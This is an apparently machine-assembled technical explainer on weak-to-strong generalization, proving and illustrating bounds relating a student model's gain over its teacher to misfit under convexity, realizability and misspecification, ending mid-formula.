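# Weak-to-strong generalization when the strong model is misspecified

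## What does a weak-to-strong guarantee promise, and what does it assume?

Weak-to-strong generalization is the finding that a capable model (the student) can become more accurate than a weaker model (the teacher) after learning a task only from the teacher's answers. Researchers care about this mainly because they expect trouble supervising AI systems that outperform people. Developers now steer models by rewarding the answers that human judges prefer, and human judges will make mistakes about work they cannot follow. Experiments in which a small model supervises a large one can stand in for that situation today.

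Engineers first train the teacher on clean labels, which are correct answers, possibly with some noise. The teacher then predicts answers for new inputs. These predictions are the weak labels, and the engineers train the student on them alone. The inputs have to be new because a teacher can memorize the answers it trained on, and repeating those answers would give the student clean labels.

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, ran this procedure at OpenAI with language models from the GPT-4 family. The student beat its teacher in nearly every setting. On 22 language datasets, a GPT-4 student with a teacher about as capable as GPT-2 typically closed half of the performance gap between that teacher and a GPT-4 trained on clean labels. Students usually closed only about a tenth of the gap when predicting which chatbot replies people prefer.

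Training pushes the student to agree with the teacher, even where the teacher is wrong, so it isn't obvious why the student should do better. The best-known explanation is a theorem in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur, 2024). It shows that under certain conditions, the student must improve on its teacher by at least an amount that one can measure without clean labels.

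### Functions as points

The theorem concerns regression, where every answer is a number. Inputs x come from a distribution P, and the target f is the true function from inputs to answers. The teacher computes the function t, and the trained student computes s. A model's error is its mean squared error, which is the squared difference between its answer and f(x), averaged over P.

That average behaves like a squared distance, and the whole argument rests on taking this literally. Picture every function as a point, and let the squared distance between two functions g and h be

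‖g − h‖² = the average of (g(x) − h(x))² over inputs x from P.

If there are only two inputs, a function is a pair of numbers, so it is a point in the plane. More inputs add more coordinates, but angles and right triangles work the same way. The inner product ⟨g, h⟩ is the average of g(x)h(x). It is zero when g and h are at a right angle and negative when the angle between them is obtuse.

The student cannot reach every point. Charikar and colleagues have in mind a large pretrained network whose internal features stay frozen while training adjusts only the last layer, a weighted sum of those features. The student class F is the set of functions that training can reach, in this case all the weighted sums. This class is convex, meaning that it contains every weighted average of any two of its members: mix two weighted sums of the same features in any proportion and the result is another weighted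 sum. (Convexity is a property of the set. The individual functions in it can have any shape.)

The problem is realizable if the target belongs to F; otherwise, the student is misspecified. The approximation error ε is the mean squared error of the best function in F, which is the squared distance from the target to F.

With squared loss and unlimited weak labels, training picks the member of F closest to t, called the projection of t onto F. The misfit, M = ‖s − t‖², is the error of the trained student s on the teacher's labels. The gain is the teacher's error minus the student's error, ‖t − f‖² − ‖s − f‖², and a negative gain is harm. Running both models on the same unlabeled inputs is enough to measure the misfit, but not the gain, which also depends on the truth f.

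### The theorem and its proof

Theorem 1 of Charikar and colleagues connects the two quantities. Suppose the loss is squared error, F is convex, the target belongs to F, and s is the projection of t onto F. Then

‖s − f‖² ≤ ‖t − f‖² − ‖s − t‖².

The student's error is lower than the teacher's by at least the misfit, which Charikar and colleagues describe as the erroneous knowledge that the student does not obtain from the teacher. Since the misfit cannot be negative, the student cannot be worse than its teacher.

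The proof needs only school algebra. Take the route from teacher to target and break it at the student: f − t = (f − s) + (s − t). Squaring and averaging gives

‖f − t‖² = ‖f − s‖² + ‖s − t‖² + 2⟨f − s, s − t⟩.

The left side is the teacher's error. The first two terms on the right are the student's error and the misfit, so the theorem holds exactly when the last term, the cross term, is zero or positive.

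To find its sign, move the student a small way towards the target. For λ between 0 and 1, let

s_λ = (1 − λ)s + λf = s + λ(f − s).

This point is a weighted average of s and f. Both belong to F: s because training picked it from F, and f because the problem is realizable. Since F is convex, s_λ belongs to F too. But s is the closest member of F to the teacher, so s_λ cannot be closer:

‖s_λ − t‖² ≥ ‖s − t‖².

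Expanding the left side turns this into

‖s − t‖² + 2λ⟨f − s, s − t⟩ + λ²‖f − s‖² ≥ ‖s − t‖².

Cancel the misfit on both sides and divide by λ:

2⟨f − s, s − t⟩ + λ‖f − s‖² ≥ 0.

As λ shrinks to zero, the second term vanishes. The first does not depend on λ, so the cross term is at least zero, which completes the proof.

In the triangle formed by s, the teacher and the target, the angle at s is at least 90 degrees, so the squared distance from teacher to target is at least the sum of the squared distances from s to each of them. Charikar and colleagues take this fact about convex sets from Elad Hazan's textbook *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization* (2019).

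The guarantee is stronger for the last-layer student because its class is a linear subspace, the many-dimensional version of a line or plane through the origin. This means s + λ(f − s) stays in F even when λ is negative. A negative λ moves the student away from the target, which shows that the cross term is at most zero. Together with the earlier bound, this makes the cross term exactly zero, so the gain equals the misfit. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) recovers this equality as a special case of a formula for several teachers. The equality also explains why gain and misfit match almost perfectly in Charikar and colleagues' realizable experiments, where the theorem alone would allow the gain to be larger.

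### An example with two inputs

Suppose there are two equally likely inputs, A and B. The student has one frozen feature, equal to 1 at A and 2 at B, and training sets its weight a. The student class therefore contains the functions with values (a, 2a), which form a line through the origin. The true answers are 2 at A and 4 at B, so the target is on this line, at a = 2. The teacher outputs 5 for both inputs.

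Training minimizes the average of (a − 5)² and (2a − 5)². Setting the derivative to zero gives 10a = 30, so a = 3.

| | Answer at A | Answer at B | Mean squared error against the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Teacher | 5 | 5 | (9 + 1)/2 = 5 |
| Student | 3 | 6 | (1 + 4)/2 = 2.5 |

The misfit is the average of (3 − 5)² and (6 − 5)², which is 2.5. The teacher's error minus the misfit is 5 − 2.5 = 2.5, which exactly equals the student's error, as it should for a line.

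The teacher's mistake, (3, 1), is the sum of (1, 2) and (2, −1). The first piece lies along the student's line, so the student can represent it and copies it. This piece is the transmitted error. The second piece is at right angles to the line, so no choice of weight can reproduce any of it. Each piece has a mean square of 2.5, so the transmitted error is half of the teacher's total of 5.

How the teacher's error splits between the part along the line and the part at right angles to it matters more than the error's size. A teacher that answered (4, 3) would have an error of 2.5, all of it at right angles to the line, and its student would land on the target. If the teacher answered (3, 6), its error would also be 2.5, but the student would copy all of it. Li and Cai's central point is that a student inherits in full an error that it can represent, even a small one, and filters out one that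 it cannot, even a large one.

The gain can exceed the misfit when the set of allowed functions has a boundary. Suppose training caps the weight at 2.5. The set is still convex and still contains the target, but the student now stops at (2.5, 5), the closest it can get to the teacher. Its error is 0.625 and the misfit is 3.125. The gain is 4.375, which exceeds the misfit because the cap happens to keep the student from copying part of the teacher's error.

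At input B in the table, the teacher is off by 1 and the student is off by 2. The theorem concerns the average over inputs, so a student can satisfy it while doing worse than its teacher on half of them.

### What the theorem leaves free, and what it needs

The proof places no restrictions on the teacher, so the inequality holds whether the function t comes from a small network, a large one, a broken one or a person guessing. The mathematics doesn't use the labels "weak" and "strong" either, only the position of F relative to t and f. But the guarantee is only relative to the teacher. If a terrible teacher's mistakes lie inside the student's class, the student will be equally terrible, and the theorem still holds with a gain of zero.

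The student has to be the exact minimizer, because the proof relies on no member of F being closer to the teacher. Real training only gets close to the minimum, but Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025), in *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, prove that sufficiently precise training keeps any violation of the inequality below whatever level one is willing to accept. They also extend the result to other losses, including cross-entropy. The precision needed in practice depends on the problem. In the two-input example, a student with a misfit of 2.51 instead of 2.50 has a weight of about 3.06 or 2.94, and a true error of 2.83 or 2.19. An optimization shortfall of 0.01 has moved the true error by about 0.3, in either direction. A finite set of weak labels shifts the minimum in a similar way.

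The theorem also assumes that the inputs for training the student and for testing both models come from the same distribution. If the student in the example stays the same but the test mix changes to 10 percent A and 90 percent B, the teacher's error falls to 0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.8, while the student's rises to 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 4 = 3.7. This student has a higher error than its teacher whenever A makes up less than 3/11 of the test inputs. If the student is trained on the new mix instead, its weight becomes about 2.57 and its error about 1.2, which is again below the teacher's 1.8.

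The theorem does allow a shift between the teacher's training data and the student's, since t can be anything. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025) trained a teacher on ordinary photographs and had it label corrupted ones. For 11 of 19 kinds of corruption, the student ended up less accurate than the teacher. The same-distribution condition still held, because the student was trained and tested on the same kind of corrupted image. The shift made the weak labels worse, but the theorem allows arbitrarily bad labels, so some other condition must have failed. The candidates include the task, which was classification scored by accuracy rather than regression under squared error.

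### A student that can copy its teacher

If F is large enough to contain the teacher t, the closest member of F to t is t itself. Training then returns s = t, so the misfit and the gain are both zero. In the example, a student with a second feature could produce any pair of answers, so it would learn to answer 5 to everything, as the teacher does. The class would still be convex and contain the target, so every assumption of the guarantee would hold, but the student would not improve on the teacher.

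The theorem requires a student class that contains the truth but cannot represent the teacher's mistakes. Enlarging the class makes it more likely to contain the truth, but also more likely to contain the mistakes. A class built on a large network's frozen features can meet both requirements if those features suit the task and the teacher's mistakes depend on features the student lacks. To argue that the features suit the task, Charikar and colleagues compare the network to a person who speaks several languages and finds the next one easy to learn. The theorem assumes the features are good enough, but whether they are for a given network and task is an empirical question.

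Burns and colleagues noted in their original paper that, with infinite data, naive training on weak labels should produce perfect imitation and recover none of the gap. Their own students trained on limited data for a small number of passes, which allows for sources of gain that Theorem 1 does not cover. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Even in Random Feature Networks, Provably* (Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) studies students that are more expressive than their teachers. Such a student reproduces the teacher's mistakes if trained to convergence, so any gain comes from stopping early. For example, if the one-feature student's weight starts at zero, it rises towards 3 and passes the true value, 2, on the way, so stopping early can reduce the error. If the teacher pulled the weight to 1 instead, stopping early would leave it further from 2.

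The number of weak labels can have a similar effect. Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026), in *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, analyze linear regression in which teacher and student share the same class and both train to convergence. The student still beats the teacher, but only with an intermediate number of weak labels. With too few, the student gets too little signal, and with too many it inherits the teacher's noise. "Zero misfit, zero gain" therefore applies to exact fitting with unlimited labels.

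### Two ways to leave the theorem

Mulgund and Pabbaraju list convexity and realizability as separate conditions, and either can fail while the other holds. Their proof uses both in the same line, to show that s_λ is in F.

Without convexity, the guarantee can fail even when the problem is realizable. Suppose the student can compute only two functions, (2, 4) and (6, 6). The target is still (2, 4), so the problem is realizable, and the teacher still answers (5, 5). The teacher's squared distance is 5 from the first function and 1 from the second, so training correctly picks the second. The student's error is then (16 + 4)/2 = 10, twice the teacher's. A convex class would also contain the halfway point (4, 5), whose squared distance from the teacher is only 0.5, and training would have moved towards it. Here that point is missing, so the nudge in the proof leads out of the class. Real classes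 rarely contain so few functions, but many are not convex. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2025) points out that the softmax, the standard final step that turns a classifier's scores into probabilities, already breaks convexity. Training all the layers of a network, and not just the last, generally breaks it too.

Theorem 1's bound can also fail when the target lies outside the class. In the earlier example with the convex line of functions (a, 2a), if the true answers are 5 and 5, the teacher is now perfect, but the student still goes to (3, 6) because its training data have not changed. The student's error is 2.5, which is the approximation error ε, since no function on the line does better against this target. Theorem 1 would put the student's error at or below 0 − 2.5, which is impossible.

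In this second case, because F is convex, the proof still works if the target is replaced by the member of F closest to it. The student is therefore guaranteed to approximate that member at least as well as the teacher does. Charikar and colleagues' Theorem 2 bounds the error from this replacement by a term that vanishes as ε goes to zero. If the class is not convex, the proof does not go through, even when the class contains the target.

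The misfit does not show whether the student is better or worse than its teacher. The student on the line gains 2.5 over its teacher if the true answers are 2 and 4 but loses 2.5 if they are 5 and 5, even though the weak labels, the trained student and the misfit are the same in both cases.

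## What does a misspecified student converge to?

The function a student converges to depends on its labels and on the functions it can learn, regardless of the ground truth. Since the 1960s, statisticians have studied what misspecified models converge to. They usually considered models that were too simple for the data, but the same mathematics applies to a student trained on weak labels.

### A student that fits straight lines

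Suppose the target is f(x) = x², the inputs are uniform between 0 and 1, and the student can only fit straight lines, a + bx. This student class is convex, but no line matches the target.

With unlimited clean labels, training finds the line with the lowest mean squared error. At that line the error x² − a − bx must average zero, or else moving the line up or down would help. The product of the error and x must also average zero, or else tilting the line would help. On this interval x, x² and x³ average 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4, so the two conditions are

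1/3 = a + b/2 and 1/4 = a/2 + b/3.

The solution is b = 1 and a = −1/6, so the best line is x − 1/6. It is too low near both ends of the interval and too high in the middle. Its mean squared error, the average of (x² − x + 1/6)², is the approximation error ε = 1/180, or about 0.0056, which more data cannot reduce.

### Maximum likelihood with the wrong model

Least squares is a case of maximum likelihood, the method of choosing the parameters that make the observed data most probable. In a model where labels are normally distributed around a line a + bx with a fixed spread, the log of a label's probability density is a constant minus a positive multiple of (y − a − bx)². The line that maximizes the average log-likelihood therefore also minimizes the average squared error.

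To describe where maximum likelihood ends up when the model is wrong, statisticians use the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. Let p be the true distribution of the labels and q_θ the model's distribution when its parameters are θ. Then

KL(p‖q_θ) = the average of log p(y) − log q_θ(y) over labels y drawn from p.

The divergence is zero if the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. Swapping p and q changes its value, so it is not an ordinary distance, and this asymmetry matters for classifiers. Suppose a coin lands heads 70 percent of the time and a model allows only 50 or 90 percent. Both options are 20 points off, but the divergence is 0.08 for 50 percent and 0.15 for 90 percent, so with enough tosses maximum likelihood chooses 50 percent.

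Breheny's lecture slides, *Likelihood with an incorrect model* (2025), give the argument for convergence. As data accumulate, the average log-likelihood approaches its expected value under p. The log p(y) term in the divergence does not involve θ, so the θ that maximizes the expected log-likelihood also minimizes the divergence. This θ is the pseudo-true value, θ*. The proof requires θ* to be unique and the averages to converge uniformly over the possible values of θ.

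For a model that predicts labels from inputs, the divergence is averaged over inputs too. With lines and normal scatter of variance σ², it equals ‖f − g‖²/(2σ²) plus a constant that is the same for every line g. Maximum likelihood therefore converges to the projection of f onto the class. (Labels without noise have no density to put into the formula. But Breheny notes that almost the same proofs work for any estimator that sets the average of some function to zero, as least squares does with its two conditions.)

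Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, studied the Bayesian version, where data update a probability distribution over parameters. Under certain conditions, this distribution eventually concentrates on a fixed set. The set contains only the true value if the model is correct, but it can contain several points if the model is wrong, as can happen when the student class is not convex. Huber (1967) gave very general conditions under which maximum likelihood converges even when the model is wrong. White (1982), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Misspecified Models*, brought these results into one framework and emphasized the KL divergence interpretation, which Berk had mentioned only in passing.

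White also warned that the limit may or may not be correct for the parameters one cares about. Breheny gives the example of fitting a normal distribution to data from a gamma distribution, which is skewed. The fitted mean and variance converge to the correct values, but the fitted skewness stays at zero however much data there is.

### The sandwich formula

With finite data the estimate θ̂ scatters around θ*. For n independent examples, and under some smoothness conditions,

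√n(θ̂ − θ*) → N(0, B⁻¹MB⁻¹).

When n is large, θ̂ is roughly normal around θ*, with variance B⁻¹MB⁻¹/n. Both B and M come from the score, the derivative of one example's log-likelihood with respect to θ. The score averages zero at θ*. B measures how quickly that average changes as θ moves away from θ*, and M is the variance of the score from one example to the next. The variance of the estimate therefore shrinks as B grows and increases with M. With several parameters, B and M are matrices, and statisticians call this the sandwich formula because B⁻¹ appears on both sides of M. If the model is correct, B equals M and the formula reduces to the textbook variance, B⁻¹/n.

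With σ² set to 1, B for the slope of the student's line is the variance of the inputs, 1/12. M is the average of (x − 1/2)²(x² − x + 1/6)², which is 11/15,120. The variance of the slope is therefore M/(B²n) = 144 × 11/(15,120n) = 11/(105n). With 100 clean labels, the slope typically differs from 1 by about 0.03.

These labels contain no noise. The slope varies because the curve is steeper on the right, so a sample with more inputs there gives a steeper line. *Models as Approximations, Part I* (Buja, Berk and colleagues, 2014) calls this a "conspiracy" of nonlinearity and random inputs. It splits M into a part from noise in the labels and a part from the gap between the true curve and the best line. Only the second part exists here. The textbook formula treats that gap as ordinary noise of equal size everywhere. It gives a variance of 1/15 divided by n, which understates the standard deviation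 by about a fifth.

The discrepancy can be larger in real data. Buja and colleagues regressed the number of homeless people in 505 Los Angeles census tracts on six tract features. The sandwich standard error was 1.8 times the textbook one for the share of industrial buildings, but 0.6 times for median income.

Freedman (2006), in *On the So-Called “Huber Sandwich Estimator” and “Robust Standard Errors”*, objected that if a model is seriously wrong, the sandwich estimator may correct the variance, but the parameters are probably meaningless except as descriptive statistics. The objection matters less for prediction, because a student's best line is useful if its error is small, whatever its slope means. But it applies strongly to weak labels, because the sandwich estimator then describes how the student's estimates scatter around a point that the teacher's mistakes have moved.

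White (1989) later treated neural network training as statistical estimation in *Learning in Artificial Neural Networks*. The theorem applies to a student that trains only a last layer on frozen features, as long as none of the features is redundant and the labels far outnumber the weights. It does not directly cover a network that trains all its layers. Swapping two hidden units leaves such a network's function unchanged, so the best parameters are not unique, and large networks often have more parameters than training examples. The function the network computes may still converge, but proving that requires other methods.

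### Two pseudo-true targets

This theory does not require the labels to be correct. The distribution p is whatever produces the training labels, so a student has one pseudo-true target for clean labels and another for weak labels. f* denotes the projection of the truth f, and s, as before, denotes the projection of the teacher t. Li and Cai likewise apply the same projection to the target and the teacher in their analysis.

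Suppose the teacher in the straight-line example answers x³, which is too low everywhere between 0 and 1. The conditions for the best line are the same as before, except that the left-hand sides are now the averages of x³ and x⁴, which are 1/4 and 1/5. The solution is s = 0.9x − 0.2, compared with f* = x − 1/6. The sandwich formula gives the scatter of the slope around each limit:

| Number of labels | Slope from clean labels | Slope from weak labels |
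|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 ± 0.032 | 0.9 ± 0.049 |
| 10,000 | 1 ± 0.003 | 0.9 ± 0.005 |
| Unlimited | 1 | 0.9 |

The ranges are one standard deviation. With 100 weak labels, the student has a small chance of learning the slope that clean labels would give. With 10,000, the student's slope is 20 standard deviations away from that slope. Adding weak labels makes the student learn the teacher's version of the line more consistently.

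*Assumption Lean Regression* (2018) distinguishes the bias in estimating the best approximation, which vanishes quickly as data accumulate, from the gap between that approximation and the truth, which remains however much data there is. Weak labels add another gap, between s and f*, that more data also can't remove.

Yamamoto and Wainwright (2026), in *Residual-as-Teacher*, prove a version of this for kernel ridge regression, a flexible method that fits smooth curves with a penalty on complexity. Their teacher has a fixed bias, and the student's inputs come from a different distribution. If the student is trained to match the teacher's outputs, its prediction error stays above a constant at every sample size, regardless of tuning. The same teacher and student can reach the best possible rate of improvement with another training procedure, so the persistent error comes from the matching.

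White's paper also contains tests for misspecification, some of which rely on B and M agreeing when the model is correct. With weak labels, such a test can check whether the student class contains the teacher but not whether it contains the truth, because the test uses no true labels.

### How far apart the two targets can be

For a convex class under squared loss, f* and s are never further apart than the target and the teacher. The proof uses the angle argument behind Charikar and colleagues' theorem twice, with members of F in place of the target. Since s is the projection of t, and f* is a member of F,

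⟨f* − s, s − t⟩ ≥ 0.

The roles can also be reversed. Since f* is the projection of f, and s is a member of F,

⟨s − f*, f* − f⟩ ≥ 0.

Now rewrite the second inequality as ⟨f* − s, f − f*⟩ ≥ 0 and add it to the first:

⟨f* − s, (f − t) − (f* − s)⟩ ≥ 0, so ‖f* − s‖² ≤ ⟨f* − s, f − t⟩.

An inner product is never larger than the product of the two lengths (the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality), so the right side is at most ‖f* − s‖ · ‖f − t‖. Dividing by ‖f* − s‖ gives

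‖f* − s‖ ≤ ‖f − t‖.

If f* = s there is nothing to divide by, but then the claim is obvious.

In the example, the squared distance between the two lines, f* and s, is 7/900, or about 0.0078. The student class is linear, so f* − s is exactly the projection of f − t onto that class, and this squared distance is the transmitted error. It is about 82 percent of the teacher's total error, which is 1/105, or about 0.0095.

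With an accurate teacher, a student in a convex class therefore ends up close to where it would with clean labels. This doesn't guarantee that the student outperforms its teacher, because the student also has the approximation error ε, which the teacher may not have.

### The inputs move the target

If the inputs are uniform between 1 and 2 instead, the best line changes. Substituting x = 1 + u, with u between 0 and 1, gives x² = 1 + 2u + u². The best line for u² is u − 1/6, as before, so the best line for x² is 3u + 5/6, or 3x − 13/6. The approximation error is still 1/180, but the slope has tripled. A student that keeps the old line, x − 1/6, has a mean squared error of 241/180 (about 1.34) on the new interval, 241 times the error of the best line there.

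Buja and colleagues prove that, for linear least squares, the best coefficients depend on the distribution of the inputs if and only if the function behind the labels is nonlinear. A linear function would give the same line on both intervals. They also point out that a wrong model can look right over a narrow range. In this example, halving the interval's width divides ε by 16, because ε is proportional to the fourth power of the width. Someone who tests the student only on a narrow range could easily miss the misspecification.

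A student trained on weak labels fits the teacher's function. Its limit can therefore depend on the inputs even if the problem is realizable, as in the two-input example. In the straight-line example, a student trained on the x³ teacher's labels converges to 6.9x − 6.6 on the interval from 1 to 2. The squared distance between the two pseudo-true targets grows from 0.0078 to 3.27, mainly because the teacher is much less accurate on this interval.

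The classic remedy for a mismatch between training and test inputs, from Shimodaira's *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (2000), is to weight each training example by the ratio of its input's test density to its training density. Suppose a linear student learns y = x² from inputs uniform between 0 and 2, but the test inputs are uniform between 1 and 2. Examples below 1 get a weight of 0 and the others a weight of 2, so the student converges to 3x − 13/6. Without weights it would converge to 2x − 2/3, the best line for the whole training range. *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?* (2023) also uses a quadratic truth and a linear model to explain why Shimodaira's correction matters under misspecification.

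Weighting makes the estimate depend more heavily on fewer examples. Shimodaira found that ordinary maximum likelihood is asymptotically optimal if the model is correct, and that partial weighting can be better than full weighting or none at moderate sample sizes. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift* (2023) proves that, for a large set of correctly specified problems, no algorithm improves on the error rate of unweighted maximum likelihood. Unweighted maximum likelihood fails under misspecification. The paper's guarantee for weighted maximum likelihood still holds there, but only if the weights are bounded, so it doesn't cover training on inputs from 0 to 1 and testing on inputs from 1 to 2.

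Weights change which projection of the teacher the student converges to, but they cannot correct the teacher. Similarly, the common heuristic of keeping only the examples on which the teacher is confident changes the distribution of inputs, which can shift the student's limit without changing any labels.

### Loss, label format and regularization

*Models as Approximations II* (2016) extends the argument about inputs from least squares to regression in general. There, a model mainly serves to suggest an objective function, and the fit estimates whatever minimizes that function. Changing the loss can therefore change what the student converges to. On the interval from 0 to 1, for example, the best line for x² is x − 1/6 if the student minimizes average squared error, x − 3/16 if it minimizes average absolute error, and x − 1/8 if it minimizes the largest error. With noiseless labels, a student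 whose class contained x² would converge to x² under all three losses.

In classification, the limit also depends on whether the labels are soft or hard. Soft labels are the teacher's probabilities, and hard labels record only the class to which the teacher assigns the highest probability. Suppose a student can give only one probability of "yes" for all inputs, and the teacher's probability is 0.9 for half of them and 0.6 for the rest. Under cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, the best constant is the average label. This student converges to 0.75 with soft labels, but to 1 with hard labels, since every hard label is "yes". Drawing each label at random with the teacher's probability would bring the limit back to 0.75. Hard labels would also affect a more flexible student, because they change the function it is trained to match. According to Yamamoto and Wainwright, soft labels have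 generally worked better when one model learns from another.

Regularization, which penalizes large weights, also changes the limit if the penalty keeps a fixed strength relative to the average loss. Suppose training adds b²/12 to the line's mean squared error, where b is the slope. Because 1/12 is the variance of the inputs, this penalty halves the slope. With unlimited clean labels, the student converges to x/2 + 1/12, even though it can represent x − 1/6, which is more accurate.

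Li and Cai treat ridge penalties of this kind, and early stopping from a start at zero, as linear operations that replace the projection. They show that weak labels can partly cancel the bias of the training method. Suppose the teacher in the example gives the labels x² + (x − 1/2), which are too steep. Without the penalty, the student would copy the extra slope and converge to 2x − 2/3. The penalty halves that slope, so the student converges to x − 1/6, the best line in its class. The same training would miss this line with clean labels. If the teacher's labels are instead too shallow, at x² − (x − 1/2), the best line for them is already flat and the penalty doesn't change it. The student then converges to the constant 1/3, which is further from x − 1/6 than the line it would learn from clean labels.

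## How much of the guarantee survives when the class is convex but misses the target?

If the student class is convex but does not contain the target, the student can be less accurate than its teacher. With unlimited weak labels and exact training, the student's error is at most the teacher's error plus the approximation error ε. The best-known theorem for this case gives a looser bound because its proof uses the triangle inequality instead of accounting for angles.

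### Charikar and colleagues' Theorem 2

Theorem 2 of Charikar and colleagues relaxes two assumptions of Theorem 1 at once. The target may lie outside the class, at squared distance ε, and the student sees only n weak labels. Let ŝ be the function the student learns from those labels. If the target, the teacher and every function in the class stay within fixed bounds, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

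‖ŝ − f‖² ≤ ‖t − f‖² − ‖ŝ − t‖² + O(√ε) + O((C/n)^(1/4)) + O((log(1/δ)/n)^(1/4)).

The first two terms on the right are the bound from Theorem 1, and the other three are error terms. The constant C measures the complexity of the class, and O(√ε) means at most some constant times √ε when ε is small. The error terms shrink slowly. Making the √ε term ten times smaller requires a class with a hundred times less approximation error, and making the sampling terms ten times smaller requires 10,000 times as many labels.

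To see where √ε comes from, suppose first that weak labels are unlimited, so that the student is s, the projection of t. Theorem 1 then holds with f*, the best function in the class, in place of the target:

‖s − f*‖² ≤ ‖t − f*‖² − M.

This compares both models with f*, but their errors are measured against f, which is √ε away. The triangle inequality converts one into the other:

‖s − f‖ ≤ ‖s − f*‖ + √ε and ‖t − f*‖ ≤ ‖t − f‖ + √ε.

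Squaring these produces cross terms that contain √ε. Putting the three inequalities together gives

‖s − f‖² ≤ ‖t − f‖² − M + 2ε + 2√ε(‖t − f‖ + ‖s − f*‖).

When ε is small, √ε is much larger than ε, so the last term dominates. All the functions are bounded, so the two distances in that term are at most constants and the term is O(√ε).

The sampling terms come from a similar step. A standard argument shows that the misfit of ŝ exceeds that of s by at most the order of n^(−1/2). By the angle argument from Theorem 1, ‖ŝ − s‖² is no larger than this excess misfit, so ‖ŝ − s‖ is at most of order n^(−1/4). Another triangle inequality then adds a term of the same order to the bound on the student's error. This rate is for the worst case. When the sandwich formula applies, as it can for a student that trains only a last layer, both ‖ŝ − s‖ and the resulting error term shrink like n^(−1/2).

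*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) extends Theorem 2 to a different loss, the reverse KL divergence, and its bound also has a √ε term.

### A sharper bound for exact training

Each use of the triangle inequality allows for the worst angle, but these worst cases cannot all occur together. Working with inner products gives a tighter bound for a student that exactly minimizes its training loss on unlimited weak labels.

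Start from the teacher's error and break the route from target to teacher at the student. Since t − f = (t − s) + (s − f),

gain = ‖t − f‖² − ‖s − f‖² = M + 2⟨t − s, s − f⟩.

Now break s − f at the best function in the class, so that s − f = (s − f*) + (f* − f):

gain = M + 2⟨t − s, s − f*⟩ + 2⟨t − s, f* − f⟩.

The middle term is at least zero, again by the angle argument. The last term can be negative, but the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality limits its size. The two functions in it have lengths √M and √ε, so the term is at least −2√(Mε). Therefore

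gain ≥ M − 2√(Mε) = (√M − √ε)² − ε.

A square is never negative, so the gain is at least −ε. The gain is positive whenever M exceeds 4ε, because √M is then larger than 2√ε. If ε is zero, the bound reduces to Theorem 1.

Fang and Guntuboyina (2017) already derived the lower limit of −ε for any closed convex set, using standard facts about projections, in *On the risk of convex-constrained least squares estimators under misspecification*. They study noisy measurements of an unknown vector, and the measurements correspond to the weak labels. For linear classes, the bound involving M is a special case of Li and Cai's result that the gain lies between M − 2√(Mε) and M + 2√(Mε).

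The sharper bound holds with equality only when both inequalities in the proof are equalities. The middle term must be zero, as it always is in a linear class. Unless t − s or f − f* is zero, t − s, the part of the weak labels that the student fails to fit, must also be a positive multiple of f − f*, the part of the truth that the class cannot represent. The harm reaches its maximum, ε, when the two parts are identical, as they are for a perfect teacher.

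The earlier straight-line example, with the target x² and the teacher x³, shows how much the two bounds differ. The teacher's error is 0.0095 and the student's is 1/75, or about 0.0133, so the harm is 0.0038. The misfit is 9/700, or about 0.0129, so the sharper bound limits the harm to 0.0040. The inequality in the proof of Theorem 2, with all its constants written out, allows a harm of 0.026.

The √ε in Theorem 2 is still the right order for how far the gain can fall short of the misfit. The shortfall can be as large as 2√(Mε), which is of order √ε for a fixed misfit M. But the amount by which the student can be worse than its teacher is only of order ε. For instance, if ε is 0.01 and the misfit is 1, the gain could be 0.8 instead of 1. That shortfall is 20 times as large as ε, but the student would still be far better than its teacher.

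In Xu and colleagues' summary of the earlier results, a student improves on its teacher if the misfit M exceeds a residual term. With the sharper bound, the residual is 2√(Mε), so the condition becomes M > 4ε. Using this condition requires an upper limit on ε, which the weak labels do not provide. The argument also depends on exact projection, since a regularized student can lose more than ε.

### An exact formula for linear classes

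Li and Cai give the exact gain for a linear class. The teacher's mistake, e = t − f, is the sum of e_in, the part inside the class, and e_out, the part orthogonal to it. The transmitted error is the mean square of e_in.

Projection onto a linear class can be done piece by piece, so the student converges to s = f* + e_in. Its own mistake is

s − f = e_in − (f − f*).

The first piece lies in the class and the second is at right angles to it, so their mean squares add:

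student's error = ‖e_in‖² + ε,

teacher's error = ‖e_in‖² + ‖e_out‖²,

gain = ‖e_out‖² − ε.

The transmitted error is part of both models' errors, so it cancels when the two are compared. The student doesn't inherit the teacher's error outside the class, but it does have the approximation error. Its total error is therefore smaller than the teacher's if the teacher's error outside the class is larger than the approximation error.

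If the teacher's error is smaller than ε, the student must be worse, because no function in its class has an error below ε. If the teacher's error is larger than ε, the result depends on how that error splits between parts inside and outside the class. Li and Cai show that, for a given teacher error and a given ε, the gain can take any value from −ε up to the teacher's error minus ε, provided that there is at least one direction inside the class and one outside it. Suppose ε is 2 and the teacher's mistake has two pieces at right angles, with mean squares of 4 and 1, so its error is 5. The student's error is 2 + 1 = 3 if the larger piece lies outside the class and the smaller one inside, and 2 + 4 = 6 if they are the other way round.

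So a student can outperform its teacher when trained on clean labels but do worse than the teacher when trained on weak ones. Clean labels would give the student an error of 2 in both cases, below the teacher's 5. A benchmark that ranks the two models after training each on clean labels therefore does not show whether weak labels will help.

### Why misfit no longer measures gain

In a realizable linear problem, the misfit (the part of the weak labels that the student fails to fit) consists entirely of the teacher's mistakes. When the class does not contain the target, the misfit also includes some of what the teacher gets right.

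The proof of the sharper bound shows how the two combine. In a linear class the middle term is zero, so

gain = M − 2⟨t − s, f − f*⟩ = M − 2ρ√(Mε),

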